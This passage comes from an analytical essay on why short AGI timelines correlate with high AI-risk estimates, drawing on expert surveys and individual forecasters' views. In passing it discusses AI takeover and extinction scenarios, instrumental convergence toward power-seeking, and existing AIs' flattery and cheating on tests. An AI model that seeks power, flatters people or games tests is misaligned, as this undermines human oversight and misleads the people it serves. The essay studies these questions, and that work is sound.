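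Two other statements in the survey are more useful. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18 on the statement that general AI is too far away to worry about, and safety researchers averaged 1.86. Safety researchers also agreed more that existing kinds of machine learning can produce general AI, averaging 3.57 compared with the academics' 2.40. So the most worried group had the most confidence in existing methods, whereas Byrnes is worried because he expects a different method. This is weak evidence because the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

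Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21 per cent of the experts were familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will all find it useful to survive and gain power. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The worry could also have come first, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

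The newest data suggest that the link can reverse between groups. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected general AI in 2047 if it arrives this century, and the median expert in 2050. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction was about an eighth of the experts'. If superforecasters are still less worried than experts, they now combine a slightly earlier date with a lower estimate of risk, though the experts in the two projects are different people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round in which the panel estimated the chance of AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population, so the institute can compare timelines and risk estimates from the same people.

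None of these surveys reports what respondents think about a compact core, so nobody can calculate how much of the link that belief explains. *Why They Disagree*, a study of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, comes somewhat closer. It breaks the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" into premises, and traces their dispute about existential risk to whether complex systems follow their designers' intentions or develop behaviour that nobody designed. A person could take either side whether or not they believe in a compact core.

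### What particular people think

Comparing individuals is the only other way to look for the pattern, but their numbers often refer to different events. For example, in the discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures imply a chance of extinction of about 9 per cent, so Shlegeris could truthfully give either 35 or 9 per cent as his estimate of doom.

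*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several well-known people's estimates of AI risk. Its figure for Paul Christiano, 46 per cent, comes from 2023 and covers every way in which people might irreversibly ruin their future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover was about half that. He told Dwarkesh Patel the same year that there was a 40 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy), which is a much harder task than any office job.

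Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, but he told the Guardian in February 2024 that the time people have left looked more like five years than fifty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, told the New York Times in June 2024 that there was a 50 per cent chance of general AI by 2027 and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Hanson wrote in *The Age of Em* (2016) that at past rates of progress, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level. Byrnes's risk estimate comes from *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025).

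| | View of a compact core | Date | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence has one and alignment doesn't ("AGI Ruin", 2022) | Nearer five years than fifty (Guardian, 2024) | Above 95 per cent (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025) |
| Steven Byrnes | There is one, and LLMs lack it (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025) | Probably 5 to 25 years (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025) | 90 per cent (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) |
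| Daniel Kokotajlo | | 50 per cent by 2027 (New York Times, 2024) | 70 per cent (New York Times, 2024) |
| Paul Christiano | Slightly worse versions of general AI will come first (*Takeoff speeds*, 2018) | 40 per cent by 2040 (interview with Patel, 2023) | 46 per cent in 2023 (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025) |
| Robin Hanson | No, AI needs a great deal of knowledge (*I Heart CYC*, 2008) | Two to four centuries at past rates (*The Age of Em*, 2016) | |
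| Ege Erdil, Mechanize | Some human abilities look deeply complex (Epoch AI podcast, 2025) | About 2055 to 2060 for rapid economic growth (Epoch AI podcast, 2025) | |
| Yann LeCun | Human intelligence is specialised (The Decoder, 2025) | No date, but LLMs aren't the path (Fortune, 2026) | Effectively zero in 2023 (Field, 2025) |

Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence has a simple core, expects it to be built soon, and thinks disaster is nearly certain. Hanson, Erdil and LeCun reject or doubt the simple core and are less alarmed about the near future. These four alone would suggest that the belief explains almost all of the link between short timelines and high risk, but they may be unrepresentative, because they are among the most prominent people in the debate and people may have become prominent partly by holding clear and opposite positions.

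### The people who break the pattern

Byrnes believes in a simple core of intelligence as firmly as Yudkowsky does and puts the risk at 90 per cent, yet his 2025 forecast ranged from about 2030 to 2050. Half of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 expected general AI by 2033. Byrnes's belief in a core raises his estimate of the risk without shortening his timeline much. He writes that if general AI were 25 years away, he would still be more likely to die from it than from all other causes combined. He also thinks it makes little practical difference whether superintelligence comes in 5 years or 25, because people should be preparing for both.

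Kokotajlo reaches an earlier date and a high estimate of risk from the expected progress of LLMs. *Foom & Doom 1* explains the difference using a formula from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it.

Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff because he thinks the right algorithm will make improving AI very easy. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes that improving AI gets steadily harder, but that AIs doing research will increase the effort even faster. In both cases the world changes radically within months, but only Byrnes's argument depends on a core algorithm that no one has discovered yet. Kokotajlo is also much less certain about the date than his headline figure suggests. According to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, in January 2026 he put the 10th percentile of his forecast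 for superintelligence at 2027 and the 90th at 2195.

A forecaster can get a short timeline from a measured trend without any theory of intelligence. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For an 80 per cent success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in 2026. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 more doublings, which would take 17 months if the figure doubles every seven months, roughly METR's average from 2019 to 2025, or ten months if it doubles every four. The median expert was more cautious and gave a 50 per cent chance of eight-hour tasks by 2030. The disagreement is about whether the trend will continue, and people on either side can hold any view about whether general intelligence is simple.

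Christiano shows that someone can also think AI is very dangerous without expecting a core of general intelligence to appear suddenly. His risk estimate of 46 per cent is far above the median estimate of the AI safety leaders, though it covers more kinds of disaster than theirs.

Low estimates of risk can have separate reasons too. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution could change only our genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network, so developers will mostly get the behaviour they train for. They compare this to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, since the child will very probably grow up to think so too. This argument would work equally well if intelligence had a compact core, as long as developers found it by the same kind of training. They add that the most plausible dangers have precedents in existing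 AIs, such as flattery and cheating on tests, but they don't put a number on the risk of catastrophe.

The rarity of the belief also limits how much of the link it can explain. Byrnes estimates that over 95 per cent of the field expects LLMs to lead to superintelligence, which would leave him few allies. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 59 leaders believed in an undiscovered core and gave risks 40 points higher and dates three years earlier than everyone else. If dates typically differ from the average by about four years, these believers would produce a correlation of −0.06, about a quarter of the measured link. If half of the leaders held the belief, it would produce a correlation of −0.3, more than the whole link. Some people who expect LLMs to succeed may think that LLMs already have the core, so the share of believers could be well above 5 per cent. But believers who share Byrnes's dates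 would weaken the link, because they expect general AI later than most of the others.

I suspect the belief now explains less than half of the link between short timelines and high estimates of risk among people who work on AI safety. It may explain more of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his best-known critics.

### Before language models

The belief probably mattered more before LLMs. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario that people often discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team's program went from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months and then killed everyone. This is much easier to imagine if intelligence has a simple core, because a small team could find it and run it without a large data centre. Byrnes says that most alignment researchers now consider the scenario extremely unlikely or already disproved, and that some laugh that people used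 to believe it.

Forecasters also had less to extrapolate from. Every program did one thing, so nobody could measure how quickly programs were approaching general ability, and forecasts depended more on a theory of what intelligence is. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on what intelligence is.

Even then, some people predicted early dates for other reasons, as Lenat and Feigenbaum did with their timetable for Cyc. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. He based this largely on the falling price of computation, and he has been mostly optimistic about the results. A survey that included enough people like these might have found no link between early dates and high risk.

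The way Yudkowsky reasons may have made the link especially strong among his readers. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion of his debates with Ngo and others, one participant observed that he believes in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible futures. He therefore considers a hopeful scenario improbable if it breaks one of these regularities, while his opponents see it as one scenario among many. Another participant objected to using a single main forecast to answer very different questions, and preferred to spread probability over many possible futures. Someone who starts from one regularity will tend to change her views on timelines, takeoff and alignment together, whereas someone who considers each question across many futures can change one view and mostly keep the others.

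Readers could also adopt short timelines and high risk estimates together. In the 2023 collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought this was probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. In 2010, far fewer people were writing about the dangers of AI, and many newcomers learned about both timelines and risk from the same few essays. Their two estimates could easily have been correlated even if they had no opinion about whether intelligence has a compact core.
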